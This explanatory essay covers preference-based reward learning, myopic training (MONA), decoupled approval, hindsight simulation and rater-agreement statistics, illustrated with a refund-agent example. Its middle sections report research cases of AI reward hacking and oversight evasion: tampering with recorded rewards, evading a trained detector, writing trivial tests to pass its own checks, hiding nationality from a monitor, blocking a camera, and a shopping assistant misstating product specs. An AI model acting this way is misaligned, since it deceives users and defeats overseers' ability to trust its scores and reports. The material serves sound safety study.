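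### When software mistakes an advantage for a reward

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume that people choose by partial return. They fit a function to people's choices, call it a reward, and train an agent to maximise its total. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people choose by regret instead. In both cases, the fitting procedure finds a number for each action such that differences in the sums explain the choices. If people choose by regret, those numbers approximate optimal advantages.

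With exact optimal advantages, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so no sequence of actions can total more than 0, and only taking a best action every time reaches 0. The discount factor also stops mattering, because the best total from any later situation is 0. Learning may even be faster, since each suboptimal action brings an immediate penalty. Optimal advantages also avoid the problem of the dog that kept walking back for more biscuits, because walking back loses points.

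Learned advantages are only approximate, partly because the data may not reveal an error that shifts every action's score by the same constant. If both segments in each comparison have the same length, such a shift changes both sums equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the constant.

Suppose that, once the refund agent has the receipt, paying the customer is the best action, with an advantage of 0, and asking a needless question has an advantage of -0.5 and leaves the claim unchanged. The table shows what an agent that maximises the total would do after different constants are added to the advantages.

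| Constant added | Refund now | Ask, then pay | Each needless question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | -0.5 | Asks for the receipt, then pays |
| +1 | -3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | +0.5 | Asks needless questions forever |
| -5 | -9 | -5 - 5 = -10 | -5.5 | Refunds now to finish sooner |

The +1 lets an agent that sums scores raise its total by looping, and the -5 lowers the total so much with each extra step that the agent takes a worse action to end the case. A greedy agent, which chooses the highest-scoring action in the current situation without summing scores, behaves correctly in all three rows, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action ranks highest. Asking for the receipt scores highest at the start, so the agent does that first, then pays once the receipt arrives and paying scores highest.

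Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, using choices generated by the regret formula instead of by people. They predicted that an agent adding up scores would never finish if some loop had a positive total, and would hurry to finish if every loop had a negative one. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these fitted the prediction. So the mistake is usually harmless, and the bias can even help if it matches what the task requires. But the researchers could not predict whether the loops' totals would be positive or negative.

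One partial remedy is to let segments continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0 for each further step. The training data then includes comparisons between finished and unfinished cases, which provide a fixed point for the constant. In the experiments, this moved the highest score in each situation closer to 0, though not all the way. Acting greedily, which means taking the highest-scoring action in each situation, avoids the problem and makes the second stage of training unnecessary. It still relies on the learned scores ranking the actions correctly.

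Acting greedily also protects against a worse mix-up, in which the software learns values instead of advantages. In the kettle's situation, the values 2, 6 and -4 have the same gaps as the optimal advantages -4, 0 and -10, so comparisons among these three actions fit either set. The two sets are very different as rewards, because values include credit for merely being in a promising position. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that mixing even a little value into the reward can produce the worst possible policy.

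Their example has a goal that gives a large reward, a stepping stone before it with a reward of -1, and a long wait before the agent can try again. If the goal gives 20 points and the wait averages 100 rounds, an agent that keeps going for the goal earns 19 points every 102 rounds, or about 0.19 a round. But the learned reward might give the stepping stone +1 instead of -1, because people like to see the agent get there. Going for the goal then appears to earn about 0.21 a round, while standing on the stepping stone appears to earn 1, so the agent stays there and actually loses 1 point every round.

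Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder toward a key but stayed on the top rung. The risk of stopping partway is greatest when the agent can easily stay at the intermediate step but can rarely repeat the final success.

### Whole answers as single actions

The way developers train language models mostly prevents these loops. A chatbot produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the rater judges the complete answer. Knox and colleagues therefore treat the whole answer as one action and the user's next message as the response to it. In the training they describe, used for ChatGPT and Llama 2 among others, developers fitted a score to comparisons of single answers and then trained the model to give high-scoring ones, without adding up scores over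 a conversation.

If the score is a reward, choosing the highest-scoring answer is hard to justify, because it sets the discount factor to 0 and so ignores later turns in the conversation. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for those turns, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The code is the same under both readings, which may help explain why the method has worked well despite its doubtful assumption.

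The raters' criteria still matter, because raters who judge the customer's immediate reaction will train the agent to give refunds, as a critic that scores immediate rewards does. If a retailer later trained its agent on the total of the learned scores over a conversation, the problems with loops and early stopping would return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew of no wide use of comparisons between whole conversations in training, so this is mainly a concern for agents that handle longer tasks.

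Some researchers now build regret into the training of language models. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, introduced RePO, which treats an answer as a series of steps and considers how the model that wrote it would have continued. They compared it with DPO, a common method that trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another AI model judges the answers, a model with 4 billion parameters won 55% of comparisons after RePO training, 52% after KTO and 33% after DPO, after correcting for answer length. On a second test, Arena-Hard, KTO scored 64% and RePO 60%. AI models or answer checkers supplied the training preferences, so the results show that a regret-based method can train good models but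 provide little evidence about how people choose.

### When raters misjudge the best decision

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledged that this is less true where people lack expertise. For this reason, they made the best route in their game hard to spot, and regret still predicted participants' choices better than partial return did. But the participants knew exactly what every square was worth, and a person supervising refunds lacks that kind of knowledge.

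Suppose a supervisor wrongly thinks that false claims are very rare, and so believes that refunding now is worth 7 and asking for a receipt is worth 6. The regret formula then gives a 73% probability that the supervisor prefers the refund. Software that learns from such choices and assumes the supervisor's beliefs are correct will overestimate how much the retailer cares about quick refunds.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose scoring a segment by its summed reward plus the value the person expects from its final situation, whether or not that expectation is accurate. The software estimates the rewards and the expectations separately. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, this method recovers the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are wrong. *SP3O* (2026), another compromise, uses a form of action value that requires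 raters to know less about how the task works than the regret model does.

A person may also judge the best decision correctly and still doubt that the agent can carry it through. Optimal advantage assumes perfect decisions after the action. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that this assumption leads to misreading data from weaker agents, because it treats every segment as if the best policy had produced it. They define regret as V\*(s) minus the value of the action when the same agent also makes the decisions that follow. Suppose the refund agent asks for receipts but often fails to read them, which lowers the value of asking from 6 to -2. The regret of asking is then 8, against 4 for refunding, and 98% of supervisors should prefer the refund. Partial return gave the same figure for a different reason. To apply the definition, the software needs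 a label showing which version of the agent produced each segment.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people do take an agent's abilities into account. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video beforehand. The analysis also included only answers that people said they were extremely confident in. Even so, people's beliefs about the driver changed how they judged the same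 videos.

The researchers then used simulated raters to test what people should believe about an agent's control over its moves. The agent had to cross a grid with a cliff, and in some versions it made random moves that it could not avoid. When half its moves were random, raters who assumed perfect control trained it to walk too close to the edge, and it averaged -8.5 points, compared with -7.4 when the raters knew its limits. The opposite mistake lowered the score more. An agent with perfect control scored 7.9 with raters who assumed perfect control and 3.5 with raters who expected half its moves to be random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At the fourth, where a tenth of the moves were random, raters did better by assuming perfect control.

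A supervisor who picks "refund now" could therefore be looking only at the customer's reaction, underestimating fraud, or expecting the agent to ignore the receipt, and the recorded choice would be the same in each case. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits and showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. The examples have to be representative, since a single video shifted people's choices.

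## Scoring by foresight or by results

A supervisor can score the refund agent's request for a receipt as soon as the agent makes it, or wait to see what the customer does. An immediate score is a foresight score, based on what the supervisor expects to happen. A later score is based on results, and researchers often call it hindsight feedback.

Suppose seven in ten customers send the receipt, which makes the request worth 9 in total, and the other three never reply, which leaves only the -1 for irritating them. The average is (0.7 × 9) + (0.3 × -1) = 6, the value of asking used throughout. A supervisor who scores by foresight and knows the shop well gives 6 every time. One who scores by results gives some requests 9 and others -1, although the agent made the same decision on the same evidence. Over many claims, the scores based on results average out to the right value, but errors from a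 mistaken forecast do not average out.

Results therefore seem the better guide for anyone who can wait for them, but the agent can influence both the results and how the retailer records them. An agent trained on recorded results may learn reward hacking, which means getting high scores through behaviour the designer did not want, possibly in ways nobody has thought to look for. The main argument for foresight scores is that they give the agent less incentive to do this.

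### Approving the action instead of the outcome

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. These agents estimate how highly their supervisor would rate each possible action if the supervisor thought about it at length, then take the action with the highest estimated rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action it predicts will achieve its goal, even if its supervisor would have rejected that action.

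Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm when an agent is guided by a supervisor's approval than when it pursues a goal. A supervisor who rates actions carelessly gets a careless agent, but a badly specified goal can produce an agent that works against its users. The drawback is that an agent guided by approval only does what looks good to the supervisor. In chess, it would play the moves the supervisor thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

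Approval still has to reach the agent somehow, and the agent may be able to interfere with it on the way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied this problem, which they call tampering. In their method, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other, k. If d is the approval it receives for k, including any distortion, the update is

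Δθ = α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

This is COACH's rule applied to an action the agent may not have taken. Suppose a fault in the retailer's software adds 10 to the recorded score whenever the agent refuses a claim. If the score is for the action taken, refusing gets -6 + 10 = 4, the same as asking for a receipt. If the score is for a separately drawn action, the extra 10 goes to each possible action according to its probability, so it cancels out on average, as a generous supervisor's extra points do.

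The proof assumes that the distortion is the same whichever action the agent asks about. The proof fails if refusing a claim raises only the scores for refusals. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

The experiments tested the method in simulated rooms where an agent collected apples. The software stored each score as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push or carry. A program based its approval on each action's value for collecting apples and did not account for tampering.

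| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% or 26% | 13.4 or 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% or 12% | 13.7 or 11.9 |
| Correct rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from optimising approval one step at a time. Without decoupling, agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they did not go looking for the blocks. Decoupling then lowered the tampering rate for one of the two learning algorithms to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

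Uesato and colleagues also tried ordinary training with a detector that penalised tampering. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But a new agent trained against the detector learned to evade it, tampering undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling makes a human supervisor's job more difficult, because the supervisor has to judge actions that never happened. This is manageable for a kettle claim, where the supervisor can easily imagine a refusal. It would be harder in a long case where the action would have led to an unfamiliar situation.

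### MONA and the incentive to plan ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the one-step idea into MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method for more capable agents. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training uses only the reward for the current step. Any guidance about the future has to come from the supervisor's approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

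r(s, a) + E[γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + ...]

where E is an average over what might happen and the numbered terms are later situations and actions. MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. With perfect foresight, the refund agent would get these scores:

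| Action | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund now | 3 | -1 | 2 |
| Ask for a receipt | -1 | 7 | 6 |
| Refuse | 0 | -4 | -4 |

The totals are the values from the original example, so the agent asks for a receipt. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval always leads to an optimal policy. They also consider approval based on how well an imperfect expert would do from the next situation onwards. The resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's, because the agent can improve on the expert's choice at each step.

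The two methods can favor different actions when the recorded rewards are wrong. Suppose the agent can move a claim to a queue whose customers never receive a satisfaction survey, and the software counts each missing survey as a success worth 10. Ordinary training gives the move a total of 10, so the agent learns to make it. A supervisor who looks at the move sees no reason for it and gives it 0, even without knowing about the surveys, so asking for a receipt still has the highest score, 6.

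Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of behaviour multi-step reward hacking. It takes at least two steps, each necessary for the high score. To show why MONA removes the incentive for it, they draw a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training.

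In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later situation, and the rewards from all of them count towards it. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all those situations and rewards. Under MONA, the action still affects all those situations, but only the immediate reward and the supervisor's approval count towards it, so the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, its reward and the approval. Because approval counts, the agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the supervisor.

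The theorem describes what training encourages but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent could still stumble on a long-run hack whose first step happens to score well.

### Three experiments

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same scores at every step. The only difference was whether later scores also trained earlier actions.

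**Writing tests and code.** The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The first model then wrote a program, and its score depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The first model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

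Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For one sorting problem, its tests repeated the same already sorted list ten times, and its program returned the input unchanged. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on separate tests that the researchers had kept back. Training with MONA produced a lower measured score but better programs.

**Deciding on loans.** The same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one -1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4.

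The agent with ordinary training scored above that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. The summary was passing information about nationality to the decision in a form the monitor did not recognise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

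A simulated agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In a version with a neural network, the researchers started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed this behavior. Otherwise, MONA could have succeeded simply because the policy never discovered blocking the camera.

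These results support the theory, though the tasks were small and the researchers designed each one to contain a hack. The coding result also depended on how the tests were scored, because MONA removed the incentive to write bad tests without adding one to write good tests. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the agent would not write trivial tests, since they were correct and easy to write. Lindner thought that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, even though its instructions were about correctness. The team had not run the experiment with a score for correctness alone.

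### Where the approval comes from

Reward hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the supervisor's forecasts in the loan task by simulating what would happen next. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality indirectly, even though training still covered one step at a time.

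Because the model was fixed, it could not learn to cooperate with the agent, but the agent could still learn how the model reacted. Once approval depends on results, anything that improves the recorded result earns approval, whether or not the supervisor understands why. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The middle column applies them to the receipt request.

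| Basis of the approval | In the refund example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor predicts how they would finish the task | Could the supervisor settle the claim well from here? | Rules out good plans that the supervisor could not carry out |
| The supervisor predicts the action's value if the agent continues | Will asking help the agent settle the claim well? | The supervisor's forecast may be wrong |
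| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A team of fraud analysts predicts the outcome | The predictor may foresee a high score without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| The supervisor finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The supervisor handles the customer's reply and scores the result | The agent can steer the supervisor into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent deals with a simulated customer | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training, except for tricks the simulator leaves out |
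| The agent finishes the task for real | The retailer waits and scores the final result | The same incentives as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. It lets the agent do things the supervisor could not do, as long as the supervisor can see why they would help.

A busy retailer would want a model to supply these forecasts. Heath (2026) tried this in the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One classifier predicted the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability that it was part of the hack. Heath used the difference between the two as the approval.

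| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data the MONA team released, so they are not an independent replication. Heath's own runs were very short, with at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The agent with learned approval usually failed at the task altogether, and Heath points out that an agent that can hardly do anything has little opportunity to hack. The pilot shows how much MONA depends on good approval, but not whether longer training would have produced a useful agent or another hack.

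### When the forecast is the weak point

In 2020, Richard Ngo, one of the researchers behind decoupled approval, published several objections to myopic training. One is that a supervisor who forecasts an outcome is still judging an outcome, even though it is imagined. In Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, an AI system is writing a book. A reader sees the first paragraph, imagines a book that will sell well, and approves, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda for AI. Training then reinforces the first step of a long plan, even though it optimises only one step.

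Lindner answered a similar worry by arguing that a harmful plan would have to look at least as good to the supervisor as a plan the supervisor understands. The harmful plans an agent is likely to come across by default will probably look odd, and even a slightly lower score would discourage them. This is plausible when the first step looks pointless, such as moving a claim to another queue, but less reassuring when it is a well-written paragraph.

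Ngo also objected to the extra work. If an agent sends an email, a supervisor using ordinary rewards can score the email 0, wait for the reply and reward the agent then. Under myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email itself. Somebody must make a forecast anyway when results take years, but many business decisions produce results within days.

The supervisor could wait for the reply before approving the email, but then the agent could again gain approval through manipulation. If the agent's messages mislead the supervisor into thinking a case ended well, the supervisor will approve all the messages that led to that outcome.

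Finally, Ngo argued that short-sighted training does not necessarily produce a short-sighted system, and Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs, and a model with a stable character might pursue hacks that its latest training did not encourage.

MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. They argue that such tricks are usually easier to spot than plans spread over many steps, and advise developers to make each step no larger than a supervisor can judge accurately.

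But people can misjudge even one piece of advice, especially when the adviser shapes what they expect. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that foresight scores have this weakness. After talking to a chatbot, a person estimates how well things will turn out using beliefs that the chatbot has influenced. Training on those estimates rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic.

Their alternative is hindsight simulation. After the conversation, a model simulates what the person decides and what happens as a result, and the rater sees this before scoring. The simulation may contain errors, but if it works out the consequences without relying on what the chatbot said about the product, the chatbot gains nothing by raising the person's hopes.

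Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on ratings of either the conversation alone or the conversation and its simulated results. Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and relied on the assistant for the details of three products. The customer's benefit was 0 for buying nothing, -1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for a suitable one, the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. When raters scored the conversation alone, satisfaction rose during training while benefit fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When raters also saw simulated results, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

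The raters in training were language models, but the researchers then tested two finished assistants with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate scores | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
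| Real benefit | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product. The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a shop that collected only these ratings could not have told which assistant was misleading its customers. This is strong evidence against trusting satisfaction scores, although the task was unusually favourable to hindsight because a single fact, which the researchers knew, settled whether a purchase was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

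Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a customer is a single-step problem, and that fixing it with hindsight brings back the multi-step problem, as in their loan experiment. They would keep foresight scores and help supervisors judge single steps better. The two sets of results are compatible, because the shopping study measured results correctly but had wrong forecasts, while the loan study's measure of results was biased and rewarded the use of nationality.

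A retailer would have to decide whether it trusts its supervisors' forecasts or its records of results more. If the records show only whether the customer complained within a month, a refund paid on a false claim looks like a success, and an experienced supervisor's forecast may well be better. But if supervisors rarely hear what became of the claims they approved, even a crude record of later losses could correct their forecasts.

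Results can also reveal good strategies that no supervisor would have approved. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. The move, now known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because a human supervisor could not have predicted its value. Similarly, sending a spare part without asking for proof might turn out to be worth 8, but if the supervisor expects it to be worth 1, the refund agent will keep asking for receipts.

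In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a strange move that wins reliably is a good move. When the measure of success is imperfect, a strange strategy that scores highly may be a discovery or a hack, and the supervisor may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend MONA only where developers trust neither the measured results nor their own ability to catch bad behaviour. In early 2025, they thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised better monitoring first.

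### Scoring the steps or the final answer

Developers face a related choice when they train models to reason through a problem. They can score only the final answer (outcome supervision) or score each step (process supervision). Scoring each step can reward sound reasoning that ends in a slip and penalize a lucky guess, but it takes more work because someone has to judge every step.

Process supervision is not necessarily foresight scoring, because it doesn't specify which earlier steps each score trains. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score for the final answer still trains every step before it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model then learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, including by means the supervisor cannot see.

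Their loan experiment is a direct test, since the summary is a written reasoning step with its own score. With ordinary training, the agent scored well with the monitor but still used nationality. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the results hardly changed. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The step score had little effect on what the agent learned; the difference came from not using the final score to train the summary.

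A company that adds a monitor's verdict to the training score, and uses final results to train every step, may teach the model to get past the monitor. Uesato and colleagues saw this with their tampering detector. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

Developers sometimes score steps automatically from final results, for instance by replaying a run from a given step to see how often it succeeds. This saves human effort, but Farquhar and colleagues rule it out for MONA because each step's score then depends on what the agent achieves. The frozen model in the loan experiment illustrates the danger. Heath's classifiers learned from sample runs which behaviour an action tends to belong to, so their step scores also contain some information about results. The short runs of 2026 do not establish whether an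 agent could exploit that information.

Scoring the final answer remains the natural choice where someone can check it exactly and the model cannot influence the check. A sum with a known answer meets both conditions. The coding task failed the second condition because the model wrote the tests later used to score its program. A refund decision can be checked only in part, since software can verify that the agent paid the authorised amount but not that the customer was honest.

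Developers can compromise between the two extremes by counting real rewards for a fixed number of steps and using approval for everything beyond. In the camera task, looking further ahead helped agents cope with inaccurate approval, but also made them more likely to block the camera. When the researchers made blocking the camera require two or three boxes instead of one, agents could look further ahead before they began to hack. A retailer could use the same compromise by counting rewards within one conversation and asking a supervisor to forecast the rest. It would have to choose that limit cautiously because it wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

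## How consistently people score

One supervisor gives the refund agent's request for a receipt a 6, while a colleague who reads the same claim gives it a 2. If the retailer asks the first supervisor again next month, the answer may be 4. Such scores depend partly on the refund decision and partly on who rated it, and a critic trained on them learns both. To measure the rater's influence, researchers check how closely different raters agree with each other (inter-rater agreement) and how closely one rater agrees with their own earlier scores (intra-rater or test-retest agreement). Accuracy is separate, because it compares the scores with the right answer.

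People can score consistently and still be wrong. Two supervisors who look only at the customer's immediate reaction may always agree with each other, and repeat their own scores when asked again, yet both be wrong about quick refunds. Disagreement does limit how accurate they can be, because when two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 cases out of 100, they make at least 20 errors in 200 answers, so their average accuracy is at most 90%.

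### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It overstates consistency when one answer is much more common than the other. If two supervisors each mark 95% of the agent's decisions "fine" and the rest "mistake" at random, without reading any of them, they will still agree about 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time.

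Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything lower. In the table, each of two pairs of supervisors reviews 100 decisions and agrees on 90.

| | Both "fine" | Both "mistake" | Disagree | Expected agreement | Kappa |
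|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are common | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Mistakes are rare | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90.5% | -0.05 |

The kappa paradox is a low kappa despite high raw agreement. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a collection of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each answered "agree" 95.0% of the time. They gave the same answer in 90.4% of cases, slightly below the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa was -0.011.

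The paradox can even reverse which of two questions looks harder to rate consistently. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, had three medical students rate each of 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay. Pairs of students agreed 76.5% of the time on whether an answer used the evidence in the patient's notes, and 58.1% of the time on whether it answered the question. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was lower for using the evidence (0.222) than for answering the question (0.347). The students said "yes" to the evidence question 82.6% of the time, while their labels for the other question were spread more evenly.

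Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. With two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 - q), where q is the average share of one label. At q = 0.95 this is only 9.5%, and AC1 for *BanTMedQA* is 0.894. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports the objection that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so it measures something else and does not repair kappa.

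When mistakes are costly, the low kappa can be the more useful warning. AC1 would be 0.89 for the second pair of supervisors, even though they never flagged the same decision. *PairPref* (2026) points out that raters who agree on the dominant category may not agree on the exceptions. A retailer that wants to catch bad refunds should therefore look at the whole table, especially at how many decisions both supervisors flagged.

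### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Kappa in its basic form treats a 6 and a 5 as no closer than a 6 and a -4. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account, and it also works with several raters and missing scores:

α = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores for the same case. The expected disagreement is the same average for two scores from the whole pool, regardless of case. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

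A difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one supervisor gives every case a 4 and another gives every case a 2, the squared difference within each case is 4. Two scores drawn at random from the pool differ only about half the time, so the disagreement expected by chance is about 2. Alpha is therefore about -1, even though the supervisors never ranked two cases in opposite orders.

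The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. In the version for a single rater, usually written ICC(2,1), the formula is

ICC = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Rater variance arises because some people are stricter than others. Remaining variance covers everything else, such as slips and disagreements about particular cases. If the case, rater and remaining variances are 4, 4 and 8, the ICC is 4/16 = 0.25. If the same supervisors then score a set of very similar claims with a case variance of 1, the ICC falls to 1/13, or about 0.08, even though they are no more careless than before. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the mix of cases as well as on the raters.

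By common rules of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, an ICC of 0.75 or more is excellent, and an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support firm conclusions.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested experts on mental health, where scoring errors could be fatal. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, and had four language models each reply to every message. Three certified psychiatrists, chosen for their different specialities and approaches, practised using the scales together for 90 minutes. Each then scored all 360 replies independently, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written which reply.

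The single-rater ICC was in the "poor" range for all eight factors. It ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI system, to 0.295, for how well it reflected what the user had said.

Disagreement also varied with the subject. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance between the psychiatrists' scores and their mean. This distance was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. They describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, though in their data the distance was slightly greater, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

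If two psychiatrists score a reply 4 and the third scores it 3, their scores differ from the mean by 0.44 on average. Typical disagreements were therefore not much larger than one psychiatrist differing from the other two by one point. The low ICCs may partly reflect the replies being similar in quality, as with the refund claims, and a different set of replies could produce higher ICCs.

That explanation does not fit the factor about AI limits, on which the psychiatrists clearly used different standards. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. Jafari and colleagues interpret this factor's alpha of -0.203 as some raters scoring high where others scored low. But a consistent difference in strictness is enough to explain it, and Rater A's average was 1.7 points above Rater C's.

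### How many raters would it take?

The usual answer to disagreement is to average more scores. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

R = k × r / (1 + (k - 1) × r)

Solving for the number of raters gives

k = R × (1 - r) / (r × (1 - R))

The formula takes a single-rater coefficient as its input. Jafari and colleagues report both single-rater and three-rater coefficients, and applying the formula to their single-rater figures of 0.295 and 0.087 gives their three-rater figures of about 0.56 and 0.22. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 4 × 0.705 / 0.295 = 9.6 raters for the first factor and 4 × 0.913 / 0.087 = 42.0 for the second, which the table rounds up to whole numbers.

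| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 12 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Clarity about AI limits | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |

Having 42 psychiatrists score all 360 replies on that one factor would take 15,120 scores, and the study collected 1,080. The figures are also rough, because scores from three people are little evidence of how much psychiatrists in general differ.

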